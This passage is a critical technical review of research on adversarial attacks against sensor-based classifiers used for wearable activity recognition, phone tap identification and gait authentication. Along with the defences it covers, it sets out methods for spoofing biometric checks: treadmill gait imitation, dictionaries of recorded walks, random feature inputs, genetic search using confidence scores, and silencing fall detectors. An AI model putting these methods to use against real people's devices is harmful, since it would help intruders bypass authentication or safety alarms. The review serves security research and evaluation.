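Sah and Ghasemzadeh used summary statistics so they could train many different kinds of model, but their attacks changed these statistics directly and ignored how the statistics constrain one another. The test between models therefore provides little evidence about an attacker who controls only the sensor.

Suppose the features include the mean, the standard deviation and the root mean square of one axis. The square of the root mean square always equals the square of the mean plus the square of the standard deviation. With a mean of 0.1 g and a standard deviation of 0.3 g, the root mean square must be about 0.32 g. If an attack raises the mean to 0.2 g and the standard deviation to 0.4 g, the root mean square must rise to about 0.45 g. FGSM changes each feature without enforcing this relationship, so it may lower the root mean square to 0.25 g.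 No series of readings can have those three values together.

Relations like this confine real windows to a thin surface within the 45-dimensional feature space. An attack that changes each feature independently will usually produce a point off that surface. Even if some series of readings could produce the point, the attacker still has to find that series, and it might correspond to a jerk that no wrist could make.

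The budget is a quarter of each feature's full range, which may also be more than the difference between two activities. If so, "sitting" could be the correct label for the altered features. In the journal version, Sah and Ghasemzadeh acknowledge that people can hardly judge a signal by looking at it and that budgets for signals need more analysis.

An attacker who had compromised the software could overwrite the features directly, but could just as easily substitute features from a genuine recording of someone sitting, without computing any gradients. The 84.78% score is therefore better evidence that different models have similar decision boundaries than that someone could fool them through an accelerometer.

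### Other people, other positions, other datasets

The remaining tests used raw three-axis windows and the same convolutional network for source and target, with budgets of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.9. The largest budget allows each reading to change by up to 45% of the full range.

To test transfer between people, Sah and Ghasemzadeh randomly split the people in each dataset into two groups and trained one network on each group. Untargeted adversarial examples transferred well on UCI and MHEALTH and less well on Daily Log, while targeted examples failed to transfer on all three. A perturbation computed on one group can therefore make a network trained on the other misclassify a window, but the attacker has little control over which wrong class the network assigns.

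Part of the difference between datasets comes from how accurate the target network was on new people before any attack. It correctly classified 81.37% of the other group's clean windows on MHEALTH and 62.43% on UCI, but only 34.09% on Daily Log, which left few correct predictions there to attack.

This problem is worse in the test of sensor positions, which used the three MHEALTH devices. For each row of the table, the researchers generated adversarial examples using a network trained on data from one position, then ran them on a network trained on data from another.

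| Source and target | Target's accuracy on clean source windows | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest to ankle | 18.75% | 0–40% | About 0% |
| Wrist to chest | 23.58% | Up to more than 90% | Up to 80% |
| Ankle to wrist | 19.89% | Up to 98% | 0% |

The researchers offer thin evidence for their conclusion that examples transfer well between sensors that are close together on the body. They tested each pair in only one direction, and untargeted examples transferred between the wrist and ankle up to 98% of the time, even though the two are far apart. They also propose that transfer depends on how many features the two networks share, which they measure by the target's accuracy on the source's clean windows. That accuracy is only about four to five percentage points higher for wrist to chest than for the other pairs, which hardly explains a jump from 0% to 80% in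 targeted success.

The test also doesn't represent a plausible attack. It feeds altered chest recordings to a model built for ankle recordings, which already misclassifies 81% of unaltered chest recordings. An attacker who could substitute chest data for ankle data would therefore not need a perturbation. A more useful test would compute a perturbation on the chest signal and add it to the ankle signal recorded at the same time. MHEALTH would allow this, because each volunteer wore all three devices.

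Transfer between datasets was weakest at realistic budgets. With ε = 0.1, no untargeted attack scored above 26% on any of the three dataset pairs. With ε = 0.9, the best scores were 40.23% from UCI to MHEALTH, about 40% from MHEALTH to Daily Log, and 82.52% from Daily Log to UCI.

Targeted attacks between datasets never succeeded for two of the pairs, and the highest success rate was 11.70%, from Daily Log to UCI. Even these few successes may not be real transfer. With ε = 0.1, targeted FGSM made the source network predict "sitting" for 0.43% of examples, but the target network predicted it for 11.51%. Examples that almost never worked on the source network are very unlikely to have transferred, so the target network probably just labels some unfamiliar signals "sitting".

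Sah and Ghasemzadeh advise designers to train on private data, because attacks transfer less well between models trained on less similar datasets. This would hinder an attacker who has only public data, but it would do less against one who can query the target model and train a copy on its outputs, as Karim and colleagues did with benchmark series. Sah and Ghasemzadeh include that kind of attack in their threat model but don't test it. In the journal version, they also suggest personalising models to each wearer. Their experiments support both suggestions only indirectly.

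### Control of one sensor among several

Many systems combine several devices, and an attacker may be able to hack only one. Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata studied this case in *Experiments on Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Model Using Multimodal Sensors* (2022), using all the MHEALTH sensors. The chest device records acceleration and the heart's electrical activity, while the wrist and ankle devices record acceleration, rotation and the magnetic field. A recurrent network classifies the resulting 23 channels in ten-second windows.

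The attacker in this experiment controls the ankle device and knows the whole model, but can neither read nor change the chest and wrist devices. A generator network takes the ankle readings and produces a perturbation for them. To train the generator, the attacker needs approximate chest and wrist readings from the same time. The researchers simulated these with an estimator network, which predicts all the channels from the ankle channels.

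The target model was trained on eight of the ten people, and the attacks were made on recordings of the other two. All the attacks were targeted. When the generator had trained with the true chest and wrist readings, more than half of the attacks succeeded even for the hardest pair of activities. Every attempt to make the model classify raising the arms as bending the knees succeeded.

The attack succeeded less often when the estimator was trained on five people, and less often still when it was trained on three. Raising the arms was still often classified as "walking", but most attempts to have it classified as "jogging" or "jumping" failed. An analysis of which channels most influenced each decision explains the difference. The altered ankle channels had the most influence on "walking", so the attacker did not need accurate knowledge of the other channels. Other targets depended on how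 the ankle signal combined with the chest and wrist signals, which the attacker had to guess.

In *A Hybrid Optimization Framework for Sensor-Specific Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (December 2025), Kurniawan, Siregar and colleagues narrowed the attacker's control to one type of sensor at one position, such as the ankle accelerometer, which supplies three of the 23 channels. The attacker still needs clean readings from all the sensors to compute gradients, which is more information than the 2022 version required. The new attack first tries PGD with momentum, then the Carlini-Wagner attack if PGD fails.

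The combined method produced the attacker's chosen label 96.46% of the time. Success ranged from 91.00% on the wrist magnetometer to 99.83% on the ankle accelerometer. A perturbation made for one sensor worked on another sensor of the same type 28% to 42% of the time, but on a sensor of a different type only about 3% of the time.

The high success rate came with a very large perturbation budget. The researchers report scaling each channel to between 0 and 1, and they set ε to 0.6. For an accelerometer with a range of ±6 g whose readings fill that range, this allows changes of up to 7.2 g. They call the perturbations stealthy because they amount to 1.7% of the data range, but that percentage comes from dividing the L2 norm of a whole perturbation, 23.1, by a range of 1,359.75. Changing all 1,500 readings of a three-axis sensor by the full 0.6 would give an L2 norm of 23.2, so the average attack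 seems to have changed nearly every reading by nearly the maximum. The preprint also gives two clean accuracies for the model, 94.3% and 98.22%.

Kurniawan, Siregar and colleagues see the low transfer of attacks between sensors as a reason to build in redundancy. Redundancy would help if each sensor had its own model and an attacker tried to fool several of them with one perturbation. Adding sensors to a single combined model may not offer the same protection, because such a model doesn't classify by majority vote across its inputs, and a large enough change in three channels can outweigh the other 20.

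Giving each device its own model and taking a majority vote would limit what one hacked sensor can do, but it would reduce accuracy. In the 2022 experiment, a model using only the wrist device recognised 53% of walking windows, and one using only the chest device recognised 54% of sitting windows. The combined model recognised every window of both activities. If the ankle device is hacked, the right answer wins a majority only when the wrist and chest models both choose it. Assuming their errors are independent, this would happen for only about 52% of windows for each activity.

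Comparing the sensors may be a better use of redundancy, because a hacked ankle signal may not fit the chest and wrist signals. In a follow-up to the 2022 experiment, this comparison identified the hacked sensor with high accuracy (reviewed in Kurniawan, Putra and colleagues, 2026, *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems*). An attacker who knows about the check could try to keep the signals consistent, and the estimator from the 2022 attack would be well suited to this.

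### What exposes these systems

Training data for activity recognition is easy to get. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2025) list 25 public datasets in *Towards Generalizable Human Activity Recognition*. An attacker can train a substitute model on one of them without recruiting volunteers. If the target's designers used the same data, the conditions resemble those in which adversarial examples transferred best.

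The models are also small. Sah and Ghasemzadeh's source network has about 5,200 weights for the six UCI activities, so a copy takes little computing power to train. Small models can run on the wearable itself, where the device's owner may be able to extract the weights and attack with full access to the model.

Cai and colleagues report that activity recognition accuracy can drop by 42.4% when the wearer, device or position changes. This variation makes it harder to transfer a targeted attack from one group of wearers to another. But it also makes ordinary errors common, so an operator who sees an odd label has little reason to suspect an attack, and a strict alarm for unusual signals would often go off for honest wearers.

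Finally, readings often travel from the sensor to a phone and on to a server, and Sah and Ghasemzadeh note that wearables increasingly send them to a model in the cloud. Someone who takes over the phone app or the connection can change the readings without touching the sensor. Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata cite work by Classen and colleagues (2018) on a vulnerable fitness tracking system as evidence that attackers can compromise wearables in practice.

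### Who would gain

Wearers have an obvious motive to falsify activity data wherever an insurer or employer rewards steps or active minutes. They have unlimited access to the device and usually to the phone as well, and security measures meant to keep strangers out don't stop them. But they need a targeted attack, since changing "sitting" to "standing" earns no reward, and targeted examples transferred poorly between people and datasets. They also have easier options, such as shaking the tracker or strapping it to a dog. A computed perturbation is worthwhile only if the system can detect such tricks, or if one piece of software can falsify data for many accounts.

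An attacker can disable a safety system with an untargeted attack, which is easier than a targeted one. Sah and Ghasemzadeh give the example of a fall detector that calls for help. Changing "fall" to any other label is enough to silence it. Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata suggest extortion as a motive, with an attacker degrading a health service and in effect holding its users hostage.

There appears to be no public record of anyone using adversarial examples against a deployed activity recogniser. Sah and Ghasemzadeh acknowledge the argument that access control can protect these systems and that few real attacks are likely, but consider it unwise to rely on this. Kurniawan, Putra and colleagues reviewed 127 papers from 2019 to 2025 and described physical attacks on wearable inertial sensors as "entirely unvalidated". By contrast, attacks on WiFi and radar sensing succeeded 70% to 97% of the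 time in hardware tests. Researchers have made an accelerometer count false steps by playing sound at it, but that method distorts the sensor's readings and needs no adversarial example.

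## Identifying phone users from screen taps

A phone's motion sensors record slight differences in how people hold and tap it. Benegui and Ionescu (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Systems for User Identification*, attacked convolutional networks that use these signals to identify which of 50 people tapped the screen. They describe their study as the first of adversarial attacks on this task. Each attack fooled its target network almost every time. However, the attacks changed pixels in an image made from the readings, and the size of those changes is unknown.

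### Turning a tap into an image

The recordings come from the HMOG dataset (for hand movement, orientation and grasp), which Sitová, Šeděnka and colleagues introduced in *HMOG* (2015). A hundred people typed answers to questions on Samsung Galaxy S4 phones, in four sessions sitting and four walking. Benegui and Ionescu used recordings of 50 of them sitting, with 160 taps per person for training and 40 for testing. Each sample runs from half a second before a tap to one second after it. The accelerometer and gyroscope each record three axes about 100 times a second, so a sample has roughly 150 readings per axis.

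The method of turning these six signals into a grey-scale image comes from *Convolutional Neural Networks for User Identification based on Motion Sensors* (Benegui and Ionescu, 2019). It resizes each signal to 150 values, subtracts the signal's minimum, divides by its Euclidean length and rescales the result to the range 0 to 255. Each signal then becomes a row of pixels.

The filters in the networks' first layer cover three rows by three columns, so they can only combine signals in neighbouring rows. With only one row for each of the six signals, no filter in that layer could compare the first signal with the last. Benegui and Ionescu therefore repeat the signals until each of the 20 possible sets of three appears in adjacent rows. With the signals numbered 0 to 5, the order begins 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 0, 2, 4, which puts signals 5, 0 and 2 in rows six to eight. The complete image has 25 rows.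 One signal appears five times and the other five appear four times each, so 900 readings fill 3,750 pixels.

### Copies that no longer match

In an image made from a real tap, all copies of a sensor reading have the same value. An attack on the image treats each pixel as a separate input, so it can change the copies differently. Suppose the loss has derivatives of 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.2 with respect to the four copies of one reading. FGSM would raise the first and third copies and lower the other two. No tap could produce that image, because a sensor reports only one value at a time.

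An attacker can avoid this by adding up the derivatives of the copies, which gives the derivative for the reading itself, and changing all the copies by the same amount. In the example the sum is 0.2, so all four copies go up and the loss rises by only 0.2ε, compared with 0.8ε when each copy can change separately. If the four derivatives had equal sizes and random signs, changing the copies together would leave 37.5% of the effect on average, and the attacker would need a budget about 2.7 times as large for the same effect. The reduction would be smaller if the derivatives usually had the same sign.

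Benegui and Ionescu do not describe any step to keep the copies equal. They used ready-made attacks from Foolbox, a Python library designed mainly for images, so most of their adversarial examples are probably images that no phone movement could produce, much like the altered summary statistics in Sah and Ghasemzadeh's tests. A defender could detect such images by checking whether the copies match, without any machine learning.

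Keeping the copies equal wouldn't be enough to turn an image attack into a sensor attack, because the phone divides each signal by its length, so raising one reading slightly lowers all the other pixels in its row. The division also discards the strength of the movement, so the same change in a pixel can mean a large change in acceleration on one axis and a small one on another. An attacker could compute gradients through these steps and attack the 900 readings directly, but the 2020 experiment didn't include such an attack.

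### Near-total success and uneven transfer

The four networks had 4, 6, 9 and 12 layers, and their error rates on clean taps were 8.25%, 8.20%, 4.45% and 5.80%. Benegui and Ionescu attacked each one with FGSM, DeepFool, the saliency map attack and the Boundary Attack, using all 2,000 test taps. Every attack raised the attacked network's error to between 99.5% and 100%.

They then tested each set of examples on the other three networks and on an accuracy-weighted vote of all four. The table shows some of the resulting error rates.

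| Attack | From 12-layer to 4-layer network | From 4-layer to 12-layer network | From 12-layer network to the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean taps) | 8.25% | 5.80% | 2.45% |
| DeepFool | 8.45% | 6.50% | 3.04% |
| FGSM | 16.85% | 13.05% | 11.05% |
| Boundary Attack | 83.40% | 25.90% | 65.94% |
| Saliency map | 93.20% | 30.80% | 86.75% |

DeepFool's examples hardly transferred. The 6-layer network had a lower error rate on DeepFool examples generated on other networks (between 5.25% and 6.45%) than on clean taps, and the paper doesn't explain why.

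Voting helped when the examples fooled only one network, because the other three could outvote it. It didn't help against saliency map examples from the 12-layer network. Voting misclassified 86.75% of them, slightly more than the 9-layer network alone (83.60%).

The clean error rates probably overstate how well the networks recognise people. Benegui and Ionescu took each person's first 200 taps. According to Sitová and colleagues, people in the HMOG study averaged 1,193 taps per session, and sessions averaged 11.6 minutes. At that rate, 200 taps take about two minutes and come about 0.6 seconds apart, so a 1.5-second sample contains two or three taps and overlaps its neighbours. If the researchers split the taps at random, nearly every test sample shared some readings with a training sample. Even if they split the taps by time, the networks may have learned how each person happened to hold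 the phone during those two minutes.

### How large were the changes?

An attack that can keep enlarging its perturbation will eventually fool almost any network, so a success rate near 100% means little unless the size of the perturbation is also known. Benegui and Ionescu write that they want adversarial examples to stay as close as possible to the originals, but they report no perturbation budget, norm or average error. One illustration, which shows a Boundary Attack example beside its original with an exaggerated map of the differences, suggests that the change was hard to see in that one case.

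They used Foolbox's default settings for every attack except the Boundary Attack. They don't name the version, but the documentation for version 2.3 suggests what the defaults allow. According to Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks*, FGSM tries up to 1,000 step sizes between 0 and 1 and stops when the model makes a mistake. For pixels scaled to between 0 and 1, the largest step is the entire range. The saliency map attack can change a pixel by up to 70% of the range, in up to seven steps of 10% each.

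The Boundary Attack's success is even less informative, because the attack starts from an input that the model already misclassifies. By default, this input is the original blended with random noise, according to Foolbox's *Decision-based attacks*, and the attack then has up to 5,000 iterations to bring it closer to the original. Benegui and Ionescu allowed only five. If each iteration removed 1% of the remaining distance, five would remove about 5%.

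This probably also explains why the Boundary Attack's examples transferred so well. After five iterations, they were still mostly random noise, which isn't tailored to any one network, so noise strong enough to fool the 12-layer network would often fool a less robust network too. In the linear model of an attack, random noise may need to be up to about 61 (√3,750) times as large as a calculated perturbation to move the score as far.

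DeepFool and Foolbox's FGSM both stop as soon as the model misclassifies the input, and their examples transferred poorly to other models, as did those of the Carlini-Wagner attack in activity recognition. The saliency map attack, which can change individual pixels by much more, transferred best. Benegui and Ionescu call it the most damaging of the four attacks, but the differences may be partly due to how much each attack altered the image.

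They also conclude that examples computed on deeper networks transfer better and that deeper networks are more robust to examples from other networks. The size of the changes to the input could explain at least part of this too. If a deeper network needs a larger change before it errs, the attack will continue until the change is large enough, and that larger change will fool shallower networks more often. Testing every network at the same few limits on the size of the change would separate the effects of depth and size.

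DeepFool provides the best evidence that small changes are enough to fool a network. Its examples fooled the attacked network every time, but the other networks classified them almost as accurately as clean taps, so the changes were probably small. They may still have made the copies of a reading differ from each other.

### Naming a user or verifying the owner

The 2020 experiment tested identification, in which the network always picks one of 50 known people, even if a stranger taps the screen. A phone that protects its owner's data needs verification instead, in which the system accepts or rejects a person's claim to be the owner.

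In the original HMOG study, Sitová and colleagues tested verification by building a template from each owner's taps and accepting later typing if it was similar enough. They avoided training on other people's taps because sharing biometric data between phone users raises privacy concerns. Their training and test data came from different sessions, and each decision used at least 20 seconds of typing. For people sitting down, the lowest equal error rate was 10.05%. This is the error rate when the system is set to wrongly accept strangers as often as it wrongly rejects owners.

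Benegui and Ionescu also tested verification in 2019. They removed the final layer of the 6-layer network and used the remaining 256 outputs to describe each tap. For each of another 50 people, they trained a linear classifier on 20 of that person's taps and 100 taps from others. The classifiers wrongly accepted 3.10% of taps by people whose taps were not used in training and wrongly rejected 3.45% of the owner's taps. These rates are much lower than in the HMOG study, although each decision used only one tap. The two studies used different networks and training methods, but this test was also easier because the owner's training and test taps came from the same short stretch of typing.

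The 2020 attacks didn't target this verifier. Benegui and Ionescu mention two possible aims, gaining unauthorised access and locking the owner out of the phone, but they counted an attack as successful if the model attributed the altered tap to anyone other than the owner. That result is closest to locking the owner out, and it doesn't show whether an attacker could impersonate a chosen person.

To impersonate a phone's owner, an attacker needs a targeted attack, which makes the network assign the owner's name to the attacker's tap. If the wrong names were spread evenly over the 49 other people, an untargeted attack would produce the owner's name about 2% of the time. The paper doesn't report which names the networks gave.

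Impersonation might be easier against a verifier, which only accepts or rejects, because any change that turns "reject" into "accept" is enough. But the attacker's tap may be far from anything the verifier accepts, and the attacker needs to know or approximate a classifier trained on the owner's private taps. Someone who had recorded those taps could train a copy of the classifier, but replaying the recording would be simpler.

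### Recent attacks on phone authentication

All of these attacks require a way to change the readings before the authentication software uses them. In *WhiteLie*, Yadav, Maurya and colleagues (2025) present a privacy tool that feeds false data, including motion readings, to apps on an ordinary Android phone without modifying the operating system. They argue that it could also defeat motion-sensor authentication by imitating the owner's data, but report no acceptance rates for such an attack.

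A thief with a locked phone may not be able to install such software. Someone who signs in from their own phone with a stolen password is in a stronger position, because they control the device that supplies the readings. A bank or other service that checks motion data remotely would therefore need evidence that the readings are genuine.

Other tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly use imitation, replay or synthetic data instead of gradients:

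- *BioMoTouch* (2026) combines touchscreen and motion signals to verify users. It kept false acceptances below 0.90% against artificial copies, human mimics and "puppet" attacks, which use the owner's own finger without consent.
- *FingerSlid* (2025) identifies people by how vibrations change as a finger slides across a device. Besides replay and mimicry, its tests include an attacker who controls the device's vibration motor and accelerometer and uses the motor to send a forged signal.
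- Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating a Bimodal User Verification Robustness Against Synthetic Data Attacks*, tested a system that combines face recognition with the movement of picking up the phone. Data from a generative network posed a serious threat to the face check but less of one to the pickup gesture.
- *A-Live* (2026) tries to tell whether a living person is holding the phone. Its tests include a phone mount with several electric motors that produce artificial movements, and the detector proved robust against them.

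Attackers who mimic a user themselves or use a motorised phone mount try to produce convincing data, while a gradient attacker looks for changes to the data that cause the model to make errors. A verifier that rejects the first kind of attack could still accept a calculated perturbation, so low false acceptance rates in these tests don't show how well it would resist a gradient attack.

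## Gait authentication and attacks that need no gradient

Gait authentication lets a phone or watch check who is carrying it from the way that person walks. It runs in the background without any action by the user, and researchers have proposed it for unlocking cars, lockers and restricted buildings. An attacker has to make the system accept someone other than the owner, and can often do this without a gradient by copying the owner's walk, submitting recordings of other people's walks, or submitting artificial sensor data.

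### How a phone accepts or rejects a walk

The owner enrols by walking while the device records. Kumar, Isik and Phoha (2020), in *Treadmill Assisted Gait Spoofing (TAGS)*, built a typical system so that they could attack it. Participants walked up and down a corridor for about two minutes with a phone in the right trouser pocket. The software smoothed the readings from the accelerometer, gyroscope, magnetometer and orientation sensor and cut them into ten-second frames, each overlapping the next by half. For every frame, it computed 136 features per sensor, such as the mean and the number of peaks, and kept the 30 that best separated the owner from other people.

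A classifier then learned to tell the owner's frames from those of the other participants in the training data. Learning these differences is not the same as learning the range of the owner's walk.

In daily use, the classifier gives each new frame a score, and the device accepts the frame if the score reaches a threshold. The false acceptance rate is the share of other people's frames that the device accepts, so accepting 40 of 1,000 gives a rate of 4%. Raising the threshold lowers this rate but causes more false rejections, in which the device rejects its owner's frames.

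Researchers usually measure false acceptance with participants who don't try to imitate another person's walk. The rate therefore estimates how often an ordinary stranger would pass, and a deliberate attacker may succeed much more often.

### What the rate means over many tries

Suppose the false acceptance rate is 5% and an attacker gets 20 tries. If the tries are independent, they all fail with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the attacker has about a 64% chance of getting in at least once.

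However, tries are rarely independent. Overlapping frames share half their readings, and a person's walk changes little from one minute to the next. Some owners are also much easier to impersonate than others. Suppose one owner in ten has a model that accepts half of all strangers' frames, while the other nine models accept none. The average acceptance rate is still 5%, but 20 tries succeed against only about 10% of owners, because they almost always work against the vulnerable tenth and never against the rest.

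Dependence between frames can also help the attacker. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a car might open only after five matching frames in a row. If frames were independent and a stranger had a 5% chance of matching each one, the stranger would open the car about once in three million attempts. But someone whose walk is close enough to the owner's to match once will probably match again, so the protection is weaker than this calculation implies.

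### Copying a walk on a treadmill

Early attempts to imitate another person's gait mostly failed. Kumar and colleagues review work by Mjaaland and colleagues (2011) in which six imitators couldn't match their target after five training sessions each. A seventh trained for six weeks without a clear result. Some imitators got worse with practice because their walk became stiff. In another experiment, even people trained in mimicking body movements failed.

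Those imitators tried to copy how the target's walk looked, although in some studies they also saw match scores or plots. The treadmill attack instead tries to reproduce the target's sensor features. The attacker first needs samples of the target's walk, which a malicious app could collect because apps can read motion sensors without asking permission. The imitator then walks on a treadmill, varying speed, step length, step width and thigh position, while the attacker records how each one affects the features.

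The imitator then starts from the recorded walk closest to the owner's. The attacker compares five features, and each one passes if more than 70% of the imitator's values fall within the owner's range. If a feature fails, the attacker uses the recorded correlations to choose a correction. For example, if a feature is too low and tends to rise with speed, the imitator walks faster. They repeat this process until all five features pass at the same time.

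Eighteen people served as owners, and one person imitated all of them. Across six classifiers and 15 combinations of sensors, the average false acceptance rate rose from 4% with ordinary strangers to 26% with the imitator. The rate was 61% for one of the most affected owners and 0% for one of the least affected. At 61%, five frames in a row would be accepted about 8% of the time even if frames were independent.

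Using more sensors gave little protection. The imitator's average success rate was 24% whether the models used only the accelerometer or all four sensors. The nearest-neighbour classifier had the lowest error in ordinary tests but accepted 41% of the imitator's frames, more than any other classifier.

The 26% average comes from a single imitator, so it is a poor guide to what another attacker would achieve. Owners similar in build to the imitator were generally easier to copy, and the imitator still couldn't match the features of some others after 40 rounds of training. The recordings came from a 2015 experiment, in which the imitator trained on the same features that the 2015 target models used. The 2020 models used different features, so the test shows that an imitator can succeed without knowing them. An imitator trained against the newer models might do better.

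### Trying other people's walks

Training an imitator for each victim is slow. Kumar, Isik and Mohan (2023), in *Dictionary Attack on IMU-based Gait Authentication*, instead recorded a set of walks in advance, like the lists of common passwords that attackers try against accounts. Nine people of different builds and ages walked on a treadmill at 16 to 21 settings each, which gave 178 recordings of at least 100 steps. The researchers tested every recording against the authentication models of 55 owners.

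When only the most successful recording for each owner is counted, the average false acceptance rate rose from 6% to 59%. For models that combined all four sensors, it rose from 3% to 52%.

These increases overstate the effect because they compare an average over ordinary strangers with the best of 178 recordings, chosen after the results were known. Each recording supplied about 18 frames. Even if each frame independently had a 6% chance of acceptance, the best of 178 recordings would usually have four or five frames accepted, or 22% to 28%. Chance alone can't explain 59%, but a fairer baseline would use the most successful ordinary stranger for each owner.

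A real attacker would have to find the best recording by trying many, or predict it from a stolen sample of the owner's walk. The person whose walk was recorded would then have to walk the same way again with the owner's phone. Kumar and colleagues found that walks at the same treadmill setting produced similar readings, which suggests that this is possible, but the attack used only the recordings.

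The risk also varied between owners. With support vector classifiers and accelerometer data, 11 of the 55 owners had no increase in false acceptance rate from any of the 178 recordings in the dictionary. With all four sensors, 18 owners were unaffected. For some other owners, several recordings worked. More recordings might work against more owners, but nine walkers are too few to show how many.

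*One Cycle Attack* (Zhu, Fu and colleagues, 2020) exploits systems that judge one gait cycle at a time. A gait cycle is two steps and lasts about a second, and different people's cycles can be very similar even when their longer walks are not. The attacker knows only where the owner carries the phone and whether each attempt passes. After a rejection, the algorithm favours a cycle far from all those already tried.

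The researchers tested six kinds of model on a public dataset of 744 people and on 20 students they recorded. Within ten attempts, the attack got past the models of 15% to 60% of owners. When the gait cycles came from people who had watched the owner and tried to copy the walk, the range was 35% to 100%. This second result comes from the 20 students, who were all in their twenties and similar in height and weight, so it probably exaggerates how easily strangers can imitate one another.

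Ten independent tries would produce the 15% to 60% success rates at false acceptance rates of 1.6% to 8.8%, which are ordinary for gait systems, so much of the attack's power probably comes from having ten tries. As a defence, Zhu and colleagues trained a recurrent network on several consecutive gait cycles, which gives the attacker a longer sample to match. They report that this greatly reduced the attack's success.

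### Inputs that no walk produces

Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar (2020), in *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs*, studied an attacker who submits random numbers between 0 and 1 in place of the scaled features of a walk. The attacker must know the number of features and have access to the interface that receives them, but needs no knowledge of the owner or the classifier.

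For their gait test, the researchers used Anguita and colleagues' recordings of six activities, which have 562 features per window. The models therefore had to recognise people across all six activities, not just by their gait. The researchers submitted a million random vectors to each owner's model. The table gives the average acceptance rates, and its last column shows the effect of a defence that adds noise to the training data.

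| Classifier | Other people | Random inputs | Random inputs after defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector | 16% | 24% | 4% |
| Radial support vector | 14% | 18% | 4% |
| Random forest | 9% | 3% | 0% |
| Neural network | 21.5% | 20% | 0% |

Both support vector classifiers accepted random inputs more often than other people's samples. The gap was far larger for a random forest used for face recognition, which accepted 3% of other people's samples and 78% of random inputs.

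For example, suppose a classifier uses one feature, and the owner's values lie between 0.40 and 0.45 while everyone else's lie between 0.55 and 0.70. If it accepts anything below 0.5, it makes no errors on real people, so its false acceptance rate is zero. But it also accepts every value from 0 to 0.40, where nobody's values lie, so a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 passes half the time.

With more features, real people's data occupies a much smaller share of the feature space. If an owner's values cover half the range of each of 562 features, the region they span is at most 2⁻⁵⁶² of the whole, or about 10⁻¹⁶⁹, so a random vector will practically never land there. But the classifier accepts or rejects every point in the space. Training penalises errors only on the training examples, so the classifier can accept a huge empty region without penalty. The false acceptance rate doesn't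 measure this, because the people in the test don't produce data in that region either.

The averages hide large differences between owners. Some models accepted nearly every random vector even though their false acceptance rate was only about 20%. This is plausible for a linear model with many features of similar weight, because the random contributions largely cancel and the scores cluster around that of a vector whose entries are all 0.5. Unless that score is close to the model's threshold, the model will either accept almost all random vectors or reject almost all of them. An average of 24% could therefore mean that about a quarter of owners have almost no protection, in which case an attacker would gain little from repeated tries against the rest.

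Zhao and colleagues tested random series as raw input to a system that recognises people by their touchscreen swipes. The system accepted 18% to 45% of the random series, depending on the classifier, compared with 21% to 32.5% of other people's swipes. They didn't test random motion readings on their gait models, so it is unclear whether the attack works through the sensor.

The defence adds artificial vectors to the training data and labels them as impostors. Their values are biased away from the owner's usual ones. For example, if the owner averages 0.1 on a feature, the artificial values average about 0.64. Training then penalises the classifier for accepting vectors in regions that contain no real data. On the gait data, the false acceptance rate for real people stayed the same or improved.

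In *iCTGAN*, Mo and Kumar (2022) generate the extra impostors with a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces artificial data and another is trained to distinguish it from real data. They trained theirs on the features of real people other than the owner. They compared it with the noise defence on three datasets, using the same four types of classifier. The table shows the average share of random inputs that the models accepted.

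| Data | People | No defence | Noise | iCTGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone at waist, mixed activities | 30 | 12% | 1% | 0.75% |
| Phone in pocket, walking | 55 | 4.75% | 0.25% | 0% |
| Watch, walking | 40 | 7.75% | 3.75% | 2.5% |

iCTGAN did slightly better on each dataset, but simple noise had already removed most of the problem on the phone data. One neural network trained with iCTGAN on the watch data also had an average of false acceptance and false rejection of 13.7%, much higher than the other classifiers.

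Mo and Kumar tested the defences only against random vectors. The defences may offer little protection against imitators or a dictionary of recorded walks, since those inputs come from real people and lie in the part of the space that the original training data already covered.

### Searching with the confidence score

If a system returns a confidence score, an attacker can use it to improve the next attempt. In *A Genetic Attack Against Machine Learning Classifiers to Steal Biometric Actigraphy Profiles*, Garcia-Ceja, Morin and colleagues (2020) used such scores to impersonate people by their daily activity. Actigraphy records how much a person moves, usually with a wrist-worn accelerometer. The researchers represented each day of data from 55 people as 24 hourly activity averages and trained a random forest to identify the person.

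Their genetic algorithm starts with a population of random days and gets the model's confidence that each one belongs to the target. It combines high-scoring days, randomly changes some values and repeats. It impersonated 52 of the 55 people (94.5%) with 50 candidates per generation, and 42 with ten. An attempt counted as a success if the model classified a day as the target's with a confidence of at least 0.20, which is a low threshold for a real system but well above the 1.8% expected from guessing.

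The model recognised only 63% of people's real days, so the artificial days passed as the target's more reliably than many real ones did. The search exploited whatever the model associated with each person. For at least one target, the artificial day also resembled the person's average day closely enough to suggest when they woke up and went to bed, which is private information.

The attack's larger search ran for 1,019 generations on average, or about 51,000 queries per person. That took around two minutes with direct access to the model. Someone who had to wear the device and record a full day for each query would need about 140 years.

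Hiding the confidence scores cut the attack's success rate from 94.5% to 1.8%, or one person in 55. Without scores, the algorithm can't measure how close a failed attempt came. The one remaining success may not mean the search worked, because the model may assign many unfamiliar inputs to the same person. These results don't measure a change in false acceptance, because the task was to identify people rather than to verify a claimed identity.

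### What the attacker needs, and what a liveness check can stop

In practice, these attacks differ mainly in what the attacker must know, what part of the system the attacker must reach, and how often the attacker must repeat the attempt.

| Attack | Knowledge | Access | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treadmill imitation | Samples of the owner's walk | The device | Up to 40 or more training rounds, then a few walks |
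| Dictionary | A sample of the owner's walk, or none if many tries are possible | The device | Up to 178 recordings |
| One cycle | Where the owner carries the device | The device or its sensor data | Often ten tries or fewer |
| Random inputs | Number and range of features | The feature interface | From one try to a great many |
| Genetic search | Number and range of features, confidence scores | The feature interface | About 51,000 queries |
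| Gradient attack | The model, or data to train a copy | The sensor data or model input | One or more gradient steps, then possibly one try |

An attacker who uses gradients prepares most of the attack before approaching the target. *Fooling A Deep-Learning Based Gait Behavioral Biometric System* describes an attack that trains a copy of the target model and applies FGSM to it, producing false acceptances without knowledge of the real user. This approach can save many attempts against the target if the altered signal transfers well from the copy.

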